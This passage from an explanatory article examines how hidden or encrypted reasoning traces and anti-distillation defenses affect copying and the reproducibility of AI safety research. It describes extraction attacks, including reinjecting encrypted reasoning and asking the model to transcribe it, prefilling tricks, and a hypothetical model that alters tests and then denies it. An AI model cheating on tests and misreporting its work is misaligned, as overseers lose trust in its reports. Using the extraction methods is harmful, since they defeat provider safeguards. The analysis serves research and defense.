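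Such differences between models are likely. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the displayed reasoning are more detailed than the rest, while Claude Mythos Preview summarizes from the first word. The displayed text of an older Claude model is therefore a different kind of material from that of a newer one, which affects any comparison between them. A script written for Opus 4.6 may also collect empty text fields, and so record no mention of testing, if only the model's name is changed to Opus 4.8.

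Researchers can estimate k on open-weight models, whose full traces anyone can read. One group of graders would label the traces for deception or test awareness, another would label summaries of the same traces, and the researchers would count the disagreements. The result would apply to Claude only to the extent that the summarizer they used resembled Anthropic's. Anthropic could run the same comparison on Claude and publish k for each kind of remark without releasing any traces.

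Outsiders can still measure roughly how much a model reasons, because Anthropic bills for all the hidden tokens and reports their number with the rest of the output. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects on behalf of paying users that the trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, so hiding it lets a bad process run longer before anyone stops it. A good summary of the trace would answer part of that objection. A provider can also monitor full traces, but then users have to trust it to look for the problems they care about.

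Researchers cannot reliably get past the summary by asking the model for its full reasoning. Several Claude models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API then labels the refusal "reasoning_extraction". OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests but still give ordinary explanations. Safety researchers who ask a model to explain itself may be refused by mistake, although Anthropic says its false positives affect fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests.

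### The July campaign against OpenAI's encrypted reasoning

Providers return an encrypted copy of the reasoning because many programs use the API without storing the conversation on the provider's servers. These programs resend the whole history with each new message. If the history includes the encrypted reasoning, the server decrypts it and the model can build on its earlier work. OpenAI offers this option to customers whose data it does not store.

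The server will therefore decrypt reasoning that a user sends back, and copiers tried to exploit this in July 2026. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they took encrypted reasoning from one conversation, placed it in another and asked the model to transcribe it. They did not break the encryption. OpenAI noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation. The prompts were attempts, as 日本時事新聞 notes, so their number doesn't show how many traces the copiers obtained.

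OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot AI, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. The evidence for the weakness itself is stronger, because outside researchers reported a similar one to OpenAI in August and OpenAI said other companies' models shared it.

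OpenAI already allowed only the organization that produced a piece of encrypted reasoning to reuse it. LiteLLM, which makes software that distributes requests among AI services, had discovered this when its router sent conversations to accounts with different keys and the decryption failed. This restriction does not stop an organization from moving its own reasoning between its own conversations.

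After the campaign, OpenAI fixed the bug that had allowed such transfers. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published on November 20, three days after releasing GPT-6.2, describes a broader set of defenses. The API now ties reasoning to the history that produced it, so if a user rewrites an earlier message, the API discards all the reasoning that followed that message. Older models with weaker protection can no longer use the reasoning of newer ones. Classifiers check requests for extraction attempts and check output, including text a model sends to outside tools, for leaks.

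日本時事新聞 also reports that GPT-6.2 loses later reasoning when honest developers replace old messages with a summary, shorten a tool's results or change settings partway through a conversation. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes more time and tokens and can make its answers worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for shortening long histories without losing the reasoning that follows.

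### How Claude's preserved thinking works

Anthropic calls its version preserved thinking. The company's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, sets out three conditions that determine whether Claude can use an old thinking block when a user sends a conversation back.

The first is the prefix check. The API compares everything before the block with what was there when Claude wrote it. This includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools the model may use and every earlier message. If anything has changed, the API by default returns a 400 error, the standard web code for a faulty request, and Claude doesn't answer. Developers can have the API drop the affected blocks instead. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the dropped blocks in a field named input_transformations.

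The second condition is that the current model must be able to use reasoning from the model that produced it. Claude Fable 5 can use reasoning from Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 cannot use reasoning from Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 cannot use reasoning from Fable 5.1. Anthropic wants to keep the reasoning of its more advanced models away from less capable models with weaker safeguards, because a copier might more easily persuade those models to write it out. When a user switches to a model that can't use a reasoning block, the API omits the block from that request without returning an error. The block stays in the user's copy of the conversation and works again if the user returns to the first model.

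The third condition is that reasoning from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, such as another account of the same parent organization. The API drops it in any other account, again without an error. Anthropic gives two reasons for this rule. A leaked transcript can contain encrypted private information that its owner cannot see, and copiers whose accounts Anthropic has banned might otherwise continue with the same transcripts elsewhere.

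The prefix check is the condition most directly aimed at preventing copying. Without it, a user could change the messages before a block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic says copiers commonly make such edits but acknowledges that the edits also have legitimate uses.

The default error is better for research than OpenAI's automatic discarding of traces because it stops the experiment, so the researcher knows something is wrong. When a trace is discarded, the model still returns a normal-looking answer, but the experiment has tested something different from what the researcher intended.

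### Old and new accounts

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an October article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reported that the restriction on editing histories covered API accounts created after August 31, 2026. This was correct for the models it named, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the developer guide, puts the cutoff at midnight UTC at the start of August 31 and adds that the check now applies to every account on the two newest models.

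| Model | Prefix check on accounts opened before August 31, 2026 | Prefix check on later accounts | Reasoning locked to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. As a result, whether a study on the first four models can be replicated can depend on the age of the account. Suppose a laboratory with an account from 2024 tests Opus 5.5 by changing one early message and letting the model continue with its old reasoning, and a doctoral student who opened an account in October sends the same requests. The student gets errors. If the student tells the API to drop the affected blocks, the requests succeed, but the model works without reasoning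 that it had in the original study.

The two would have used the same model name, prompts and settings. Papers rarely mention when the authors opened their account, so a reader could not spot the difference. New groups are also at a disadvantage, because they cannot check a kind of experiment that established laboratories can run.

On Fable 5.2 both teams face the same rule, so their results are comparable again. But neither can run the original method, and the laboratory with the old account can't extend its Fable 5.1 results to the newer model under similar conditions.

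### A transcript that loses its reasoning

The account lock can make a replication fail even when nobody edits anything. Suppose laboratory A gives Fable 5.2 a programming task in which it can cheat by altering the tests. The model takes ten steps, each with its own encrypted reasoning, and cheats. Laboratory A then adds a question asking whether the model changed any tests and sends the conversation 200 times. The model denies it in 60 answers, or 30 percent. Laboratory A publishes the transcript and its encrypted blocks so that others can check the result.

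Laboratory B sends the same transcript and question 200 times from its own account. The API drops all ten blocks and returns 200 ordinary answers. The model still has the earlier messages, commands and results, but not the reasoning behind them. Suppose it now denies the cheating in only 36 answers, or 18 percent. In this invented example, the gap of 12 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error of about 4.2 points, so laboratory B would have good statistical grounds to report that the finding failed to replicate. It might suspect that Anthropic had changed the model or that laboratory A had made a mistake.

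Laboratory B should be able to find the cause by checking the response field that lists dropped blocks. A script that checks only for errors would miss the loss. Neither laboratory can tell what the lost reasoning contained, because neither could ever read it.

Laboratory A can test the explanation by deleting the blocks from its own copy and asking the question again. If its rate also falls to about 18 percent, the missing reasoning accounts for the gap. Publishing this second result with the first would give other teams a figure they can reproduce from any account. Laboratory B could also run the whole task again from the start. That would test whether the model tends to deny cheating, but it would not repeat the original experiment, because the model might take different steps or not cheat at all.

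Bans can have a similar effect on models without the account lock. On Opus 5.5 and several others, the API can leave out reasoning that came from another account if that account is no longer in good standing. If Anthropic wrongly banned laboratory A for copying its models, the API could leave out the reasoning when other teams replayed A's published transcripts.

### Which research methods suffer

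Locked reasoning mainly hinders studies that stop a conversation, change something and let it continue. It does not affect the many safety tests that grade one answer to one prompt.

| Method | Effect on the encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|
| Sending separate prompts, once or many times | None |
| Running a conversation or agent task that only adds new messages | None |
| Branching from an unchanged history with different new messages | None within one account |
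| Branching by changing an earlier message, the system prompt or the tools | GPT-6.2 loses the later reasoning; Claude returns an error or loses it, where the prefix check applies |
| Removing private or dangerous text before sharing a transcript | Researchers have to remove all later reasoning as well, under Anthropic's instructions |
| Continuing one model's conversation with another model | The second model often has to work without it |
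| Continuing from an unlinked account | Lost without an error on four of the Claude models above |

Locked reasoning makes it harder, for example, to study test awareness by editing messages. A researcher might find that a model behaved well in a long task, suspect that a phrase in the third message revealed the test, and remove the phrase to see whether the behavior changes. Because the reasoning is locked, the edit also removes all the reasoning after the third message. If the model then behaves worse, the missing phrase and the missing reasoning are both possible causes.

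The researcher can separate the effect of the phrase from the effect of the missing reasoning by adding a control that keeps the phrase but deletes the same reasoning, then comparing the two versions without reasoning. This situation is somewhat unnatural, because in ordinary use the model would have its earlier reasoning. But the old method was also flawed. If the model had written in its trace that the task looked like a test, that remark would have remained after the phrase was removed and could have kept influencing the model's behavior.

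Researchers can replay one model's conversation on another to check whether the second would continue a plan the first began. With Claude, this now works only when the second model can use the first one's reasoning. When it can't, as with Opus 5.5 replaying a Fable 5.1 conversation, the visible text and commands still carry over. Researchers can then test whether Opus 5.5 continues what Fable 5.1 did, but not whether it would act on the same private plan.

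The limits between models also affect the fallbacks that followed the release of Fable 5, because under the current rules no permitted fallback model can use the reasoning of the model that refused. If a classifier interrupts a long task halfway, the replacement has only the visible record to work from. The task's score then reflects the missing reasoning as well as the difference in ability between the two models.

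### How much a student loses without the full trace

Anthropic and OpenAI have both measured how much a student model loses when the trace is hidden. According to 许, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs checked by people, while a student trained on summarized traces scored 71.8 percent. The gap of 8.6 points, or 43 bugs, is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. Still, 71.8 percent is a strong score for someone who never obtained a full trace. 许 does not give the student's score before training, so it is unclear how much the summaries taught it.

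OpenAI's experiment covered programming and defensive cybersecurity. Its researchers trained two copies of one model on the work of an Astra-class teacher, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full traces. They then gave both a light course of reinforcement learning. They tested the students on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components, and on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test. 日本時事新聞 reports these scores, in percent, for students allowed to reason at the greatest length, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

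| Test | Summaries, before reinforcement learning | Full traces, before | Summaries, after reinforcement learning | Full traces, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 13.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 1.5 | 13.3 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces scored higher at every stage. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits the transfer of dangerous abilities, and said it would continue testing with other students and training methods. However, a copier can partly compensate for missing traces with reinforcement learning. On both tests, the student trained on summaries scored higher after reinforcement learning than the student trained on full traces had scored before it. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, while full traces had given the other student a lead of only 12 points.

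The advantage of full traces also depended on how long the students could reason. On ExploitBench, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 percent, while the one trained on full traces scored 13.6 percent. One possible reason is that full traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps little when it has to stop early.

### The challenge from reinforcement learning

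Real copiers probably keep training the student model after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that tests of defenses give a false sense of security if they measure the student before further training. They cite Anthropic's August risk report as an example of such a test. If Anthropic also obtained its SWE-bench figures without further training, the 8.6-point gap may overstate the lasting benefit.

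Javaheri and colleagues first worked with open models, whose full traces they could use for comparison. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved mathematics problems, and a second model summarized its traces. A small, weak model then expanded the summaries and answers into longer texts that resembled full traces. They trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the expanded summaries and another on the original traces. The copy trained on expanded summaries did worse on two sets of hard mathematics problems immediately after distillation, but there was essentially no gap after reinforcement learning.

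Their explanation starts from pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A student that solves a problem in only 2 percent of attempts has a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64. Reinforcement learning can then reward the successful attempt and make similar ones more common, but it has nothing to reward if p is zero. Distillation mainly helps by making some previously impossible problems occasionally solvable, and a trace that only approximates the teacher's may be good enough for that.

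The researchers repeated the experiment with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For the Claude and GPT models, they also obtained full traces using a method they disclosed to the companies. Students trained on expanded summaries again performed about as well as those trained on full traces.

This is the strongest evidence against relying on hidden traces, but it covers only mathematics and student models of at most 3 billion parameters. On the easier GSM8K problems, training on expanded summaries sometimes made a student forget more than training on full traces. OpenAI's experiment used a far stronger teacher and more dangerous tasks, and the gap remained after reinforcement learning. It narrowed from 11.8 to 7.8 points on SEC-bench Pro but widened from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench.

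The two results are compatible. OpenAI described its reinforcement learning as light, and longer training might have closed more of the gap. OpenAI also trained its student on the summaries as users see them, while Javaheri and colleagues expanded theirs first. An independent test with large models, long agent tasks and expanded summaries would show which result holds for serious copiers. Until then, hidden traces seem to make copying slower and more expensive, but their effect on the copy's final quality is uncertain. Javaheri and colleagues still see some use in summaries, which force copiers to do extra work and can prevent leaks of passwords that a model has memorized.

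### How well the locks keep traces in

The locks protect only the details that summaries leave out, since anyone can still collect the summaries. They appear to work well. OpenAI had automated attackers try to extract reasoning from its models, adapting their approach to each response and using only information that an outside user would have. On average, the attackers obtained reasoning from earlier questions in 54.0 percent of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses, and in 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

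If attempts are independent and each success yields one trace, a copier would once have needed about two attempts per trace and would now need about 110 by the easier route. A million traces would take roughly 110 million attempts, all visible to a company that bans accounts for trying. A determined copier might do better, because the rates are averages over six attackers and the best one may have succeeded more often.

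OpenAI changed the model, its training, the classifiers and the treatment of edited histories between the two measurements, so the figures can't show which defense lowered the rate. Only the treatment of edited histories prevents researchers from changing a conversation while keeping the reasoning. If the other measures were enough to bring the rate down to 1 percent, OpenAI could perhaps have spared researchers that restriction at little risk. OpenAI could settle this by running tests with one defense switched off at a time.

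Anthropic measured actual copying instead of test attacks. It reported a 90 to 99 percent reduction in "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" on its own platform, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). By this measure, distillers would appear to have been stopped even if they had switched from extracting full traces to expanding summaries, or had moved to a cloud company that also sells Claude.

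Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the defenses work, because they need full traces to do so. Javaheri and colleagues had none for Gemini, since Google had closed the loophole before they ran their experiments. They published their code except for the part that extracted traces from Claude and GPT models. Another team can repeat their work on open models, but not the comparison on commercial ones unless the companies supply the traces.

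## Antidistillation sampling and targeted changes to a model's answers

When a provider hides its model's reasoning traces to prevent copying, researchers lose access to them too. In 2025 Yash Savani, Asher Trockman, Kolter and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed antidistillation sampling, which leaves the full trace visible. The method changes which words the teacher model outputs, without changing its weights, so that a student model trained on the trace learns little or even gets worse.

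### How the method picks each token

The provider does not know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of problems. The loss rises as the proxy gets worse at them.

If the proxy took one small training step of size η on v, a candidate for the teacher's next token, its weights would move to θ + η∇log p(v | θ), where ∇log p(v | θ) is the direction that most quickly makes the proxy more likely to write v. Training on v would hurt a student if the loss then went up and help if it went down. Testing the whole vocabulary this way would take a separate training step and a full round of problems for every possible token each time the teacher wrote one.

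Kolter and colleagues found a shortcut. For a small step, the change in loss is η times the dot product of ∇log p(v | θ) and g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A dot product is the same in either order, so it also gives the rate at which log p(v) changes when the weights move along g. The provider can therefore calculate g once, store a second copy of the proxy with the weights θ + εg, and score every token by comparing the two copies:

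Δ(v) = [log p(v | θ + εg) − log p(v | θ)] / ε

Here ε is a very small number, 0.0001 in the experiments. The second copy is slightly worse at the problems than the original. A token scores above zero if the worse copy is more likely than the original to write it, and below zero if it is less likely, so negative scores penalize tokens that would help a student.

The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

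exp[log p_T(v)/τ + λΔ(v)]

where p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature (a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises) and λ is the strength of the defense. With λ at zero, this is ordinary sampling. As an invented example, let the teacher give 60 percent to token A, 30 percent to B and 10 percent to C, with τ at 1. If λΔ is −0.5 for A, +0.5 for B and zero for C, the probabilities become 38, 52 and 10 percent. The teacher now writes B more often than A, although it considers A twice as likely to be right for the context.

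Each new token requires two extra forward passes, one through each copy of the proxy. A forward pass is a single run of a network to get its next-token probabilities.

### What it costs the teacher

In their main experiments, Kolter and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as the teacher, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the student. They tested the models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. As a baseline, they spoiled traces by raising the teacher's sampling temperature. This pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20 percent. Antidistillation sampling did the same with the teacher still at 70 percent. It worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, so the provider does not have to guess exactly which model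 a copier will train.

This protection would still make the service much worse for customers. The undefended teacher gets about 90 percent of GSM8K questions right, so at 70 percent they would receive three times as many wrong answers. They would also wait longer. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) timed batches of 64 answers on one H100 chip. A batch took 25.8 seconds without the defense and 89.2 seconds with it, and peak memory nearly doubled. Tokens per second fell by less than half, which implies that the altered answers were about twice as long. The proxy would account for a smaller share of the computation if a provider paired a small proxy with a much larger teacher, but longer answers would still cost customers more.

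### Later methods

Dao and colleagues also propose adding a small adapter to the teacher to correct its logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities. The adapter's training uses a proxy student to identify where imitation is most fragile, and the adapter learns to shift probability there among tokens that were already likely. Other terms in the training objective keep the output close to the teacher's normal text. The provider does not need the proxy after training, and a batch takes 31.5 seconds.

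When the teacher scored about 79 to 80 percent on GSM8K, the student scored 47.7 percent under the adapter and 50.8 percent under antidistillation sampling. The adapter did worse against a copier who discarded the fifth of the traces that a language model rated least natural. At the strongest setting, this filtering raised the student's score from 34.2 to 44.6 percent under the adapter, but only from 38.6 to 41.3 percent under antidistillation sampling.

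The other methods change the teacher's training or edit its finished text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) describes several. DOGe (Defensive Output Generation) retrains the teacher's final layer so that its normal output is hard to learn from. PART uses a language model to rewrite traces, removing self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait". Other editing methods change the structure and wording of a trace but keep its answer.

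Hartman and colleagues' own method deletes whole sentences. They look for the parts of the teacher's network that repeatedly draw on a few earlier sentences, and treat those sentences as steering the reasoning. They then delete up to a set number of them, starting with sentences that plan, express uncertainty or check earlier work, but keep the calculations and the final answer. Students seem to pick up these steering sentences from a teacher. On MATH traces, the overlap between the teacher's five most important sentences and the student's five rose from 0.33 to 0.41 after distillation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

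### Reading an altered trace

At low strength, antidistillation sampling can leave a trace almost normal. In one of Kolter and colleagues' examples, from a setting where the teacher scored 82 percent, the trace solves a problem about saving for a wallet in clear steps, with a few stray words at the end. In an example where the teacher scored about 71 percent, the trace for a problem about a painter's sales begins with the word "fiber" repeated several times. Next comes an apology that the model is "not designed to help with painting charges" and a claim that its role is to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call each other), followed by a correct solution. At 28 percent, a trace about jaguars and beetles includes text about rodents and alcohol and strings of Chinese characters before it reaches the right answer.

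Dao and colleagues also saw the teacher switch languages on English questions. They use the term "anti-distillation hacking" for cases where the final answer stays correct but the reasoning becomes incoherent. Once a model has repeated a word several times, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and some traces loop until they reach the length limit. According to Hartman and colleagues, DOGe's traces are grammatical but change the subject abruptly or repeat the same point in different words.

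These faults could mislead safety researchers. A program that counts refusals by searching for apologies would count the painter example as a refusal, although the model gave a full answer. A researcher studying whether training makes a model's reasoning drift away from readable English would find drift that came from the sampling rule. A correct answer after nonsense would suggest that the model does not need its written reasoning, which matters to anyone who relies on traces for monitoring. But the teacher would not have written the nonsense without the defense, so the trace provides little evidence of how it normally reaches its answers.

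Readers can spot obvious nonsense in a trace, but they have no such warning when sentences are deleted, and Hartman and colleagues designed their method to be hard to detect. It also removes the sentences that safety researchers most want to read. If a model wrote that it was unsure whether the task was a test, or that it planned to get around a rule, the method might classify the sentence as uncertainty or planning and delete it. The researcher would see a shorter, fluent trace with a correct answer and conclude that the model had no such thought.

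Fluent text can also contain faulty reasoning. Dao and colleagues checked 100 GSM8K traces without knowing which defense had produced them. The reasoning was strictly valid in 36 of 50 traces from their adapter and 31 of 50 from antidistillation sampling, a difference that could be due to chance. The counts do not show how many faults the defenses caused, because an undefended model of this size also makes reasoning mistakes.

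### Do these defenses stop copiers?

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) compared nine configurations of simpler defenses. Jiang applied each one to a copy of the same answers, which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher had given to 10,000 prompts, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each altered copy. The table gives scores in percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The teacher's scores are calculated from the relative losses that Jiang reports.

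| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's score | Teacher's own score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | about 78 |
| Medium paraphrase | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 72.2 |
| Wrong answers to 5% of prompts | 66.6 | 75.4 |
| Wrong answers to 15% of prompts | 65.6 | 68.4 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning removed | 31.4 | 12.6 |
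| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 68.2 |
| Answers cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 75.2 |

Removing the reasoning was the only defense that lowered the student's mathematics score much, from 67.8 to 31.4 percent. It did not keep the student from learning the teacher's programming ability, since the student scored 93.9 percent on a coding test with this defense and 91.5 percent without any. Jiang concludes that rewording a correct answer without changing its meaning leaves nearly all of its value for training.

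Removing the reasoning may be a less effective defense than this result suggests. Jiang deleted the steps after the teacher had finished, which should have left its final answers as accurate as before, but the teacher's score fell to 12.6 percent. The deletion probably lost or damaged many of the answers too, so the student may have done badly partly because it trained on faulty answers.

Wrong answers would hurt an outside evaluator far more than a copier. When 30 percent of the answers were deliberately wrong, the teacher's measured score fell by 18 points, while the student's fell by about 1 point. Jiang used a single pair of models from one family and did not test antidistillation sampling. Jiang also assumed the simplest kind of copier, which sends each prompt once and trains on the answers it receives.

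Kolter and colleagues had assumed the same simple copier. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that nobody can say whether a defense works without stating what the copier can do. They specify how many requests the copier can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it send and receive. They repeated the antidistillation sampling experiment with the same models and 5,231 GSM8K prompts, but gave the copier more options.

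Deleting repeated passages, which requires no extra requests, was enough to raise the student above its accuracy before distillation at every tested strength that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70 percent or better. With twice as many requests as prompts, the copier could also retry questions that the teacher had got wrong. At the three lowest strengths, the student then almost matched the accuracy of one trained on ordinary text. The defense had seemed to reduce the student's accuracy by about 40 percent, but now reduced it by only a few percent.

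Some APIs also let users write the beginning of the model's answer (prefilling). Starting every answer with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about 5 more points. Fixing the opening makes the teacher's next tokens more predictable, so the defense changes the teacher's most likely token less often. DeepSeek offers prefilling, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

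Retrying wrong answers works well on GSM8K because the copier has the correct answers. It would be harder for essays or open-ended research. On any task, though, copiers have an advantage over evaluators because they can throw away bad answers. An evaluator who retried every wrong answer would no longer be measuring how often the model is right. Deleting the loops from a trace would make it easier to read but would not recover what the model would have written without the defense.

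### Altering answers only for suspected copiers

Few companies would accept such losses for all their customers, but a company could alter answers only for the accounts it suspects. The adapter that Dao and colleagues developed would suit this use because a single number between 0 and 1 sets its strength, so a company could choose a different value for each account. At 0, the teacher behaves exactly as before.

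On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, recommended this kind of targeting in a joint advisory. They accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They advised US AI companies to take three immediate steps: detect suspicious use, share information about it with each other, and "subtly alter responses" in cases of suspected copying so that copiers gain less.

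SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the suggested changes. A company could reduce the depth of the reasoning, give a different but correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. The agencies advise against telling the account holder, because a copier who knew about the change could work around it.

It is less clear how sure a company should be before it does this. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, whereas Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese*, describes a measure for "high-confidence" malicious requests. A company that acted on suspicion alone would mistakenly alter more evaluators' answers. The advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, which cannot be right as written because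 Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies want companies to treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently by telling them about changes to the model's answers. This would help researchers whom the company already recognizes, but a company that mistakes an evaluator for a copier would not know to notify that evaluator, so the people who most need the notice would not get it. SecureWorld also points out that the advice is now public, which gives every heavy user a reason to wonder whether their own answers have been changed. Anthropic's silent safeguard on Fable 5 created the same doubt in June.

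The companies these defenses are meant to stop are probably better prepared for them than researchers are. The agencies report that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company that monitors its data this closely may notice a drop in quality within days and move to new accounts. A university group with one account and no reason to suspect altered answers could publish its results without noticing them.

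Libon and colleagues write that several major providers already use defenses that alter output, but their examples fall short of what the agencies recommend. Neither is evidence that a company secretly makes its answers worse for accounts it suspects of copying. The first example is the summarizing of reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic both document openly. The second comes from a blog post about leaked source code for Claude Code, which says that Anthropic's API could insert descriptions of invented tools into the model's instructions. Fable 5's silent safeguard did secretly weaken answers, but not for suspected copiers.

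### How a flagged account changes a score

Suppose a model answers 80 percent of a test correctly, and an alteration lowers this to 60 percent on the answers it affects. If the provider alters a share s of the answers, the expected score is 80 − 20s percent, an error of 20s percentage points.

When the provider alters 10 percent of the answers, the expected score is 78 percent. A test with 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points at this level, so evaluators would have no reason to find 78 percent suspicious. Many comparisons between leading models depend on gaps this small, so the alteration could reverse a ranking without any sign in the results.

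If the provider has flagged the whole account, the expected score is 60 percent. The loss is about nine times the standard error, but evaluators who do not know the true score have nothing to compare their result with. They would report that the model is weaker than it is or, in a test for dangerous abilities, safer than it is. If the provider flagged the account after 200 of the 500 questions, the expected score would be 68 percent. The last 300 questions would seem harder than they are, and a team that ran the test in a different order would get different results for each topic.

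A loss of 20 points is within the range seen in the experiments. Jiang's teacher lost 18 points when 30 percent of its answers were wrong, and antidistillation sampling lowered its teacher's GSM8K accuracy from about 90 to 70 percent at the strongest setting that Libon and colleagues considered useful to customers. A company that wanted a subtle change would presumably choose a smaller loss.

The usual check, repeating the measurement, would not reveal the error if the team with the flagged account used that account again, because the provider would alter the new answers in the same way. Repetition reduces random error but not constant bias. If the team asked 5,000 questions instead of 500, it would still get a result close to 60 percent, with a standard error of only 0.7 points. It would be more confident in the wrong number, and the extra requests might make its account look even more like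 a copier's.

A second team with an unflagged account would get about 80 percent. Each team could repeat its own result and would have good reason to think the other had made a mistake. If the provider had altered everyone's answers, the two teams would both have gotten 60 percent. Selective alteration therefore makes a failed replication more likely, but tests that compare separate accounts can detect it.

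A method called LADS could make that comparison misleading. Hartman and colleagues describe it as giving similar prompts from different distillation accounts the same underlying random choices. Each account still receives normal-looking answers, but a copier who pools them gets less variety than expected. If a provider mistook a research team's accounts for a copier's, a test split across those accounts would lose variety in the same way. In the extreme case, where ten accounts received identical answers, 1,000 answers would contain as much information as 100. The team would report a standard error about a third of its real size, and results from different accounts would agree more closely than they should.

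### Changes that an accuracy score misses

Several of the agencies' suggestions, such as giving a different but correct line of reasoning, should leave accuracy roughly unchanged. That would protect ordinary customers and many benchmark scores, but not most safety research, which measures things other than accuracy.

Refusal rates can change while accuracy stays the same, because the two depend on different requests. A model could solve 80 percent of mathematics problems both before and after an alteration, but refuse 95 percent of dangerous requests before it and 85 percent after it. An evaluator with a flagged account would then find three times as many harmful answers as ordinary users receive. Reducing the depth of reasoning might lead to more harmful answers by stopping a model from noticing that a request is dangerous, or to fewer by stopping it from finding a way to answer. Kolter,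 Jiang, Dao and their colleagues measure the harm to customers with accuracy scores, which cannot show which of these would happen.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90 percent on half of its answers and 70 percent on the other half, and it gets 90 percent of the first half and 70 percent of the second right. It is perfectly calibrated and 80 percent accurate overall. A change in style that removed its hedges and raised its stated confidence to 95 percent on every answer would leave its accuracy at 80 percent. Researchers would then find it overconfident by 15 points, and users could no longer tell from its stated confidence which answers to doubt.

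The style of reasoning is the easiest of these to disturb, because the agencies' advice targets it directly. A researcher studying how a model breaks down a problem from a flagged account would be describing a method the provider chose for suspected copiers. If the flagged account received shorter reasoning than an ordinary one, the model might also seem less aware that it was being tested, even if it gave both accounts the same final answers.

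## Watermarked text and repeated sampling

A text watermark lets a provider recognize its model's writing without deliberately degrading the answers. The model still calculates its usual token probabilities, but it chooses among likely tokens using numbers generated from a secret key instead of ordinary random numbers. Anyone with the key can look for the resulting pattern in the text and in a student model trained on it. The drawback for safety researchers is that repeated answers to the same prompt may not be independent.

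### How a key chooses words

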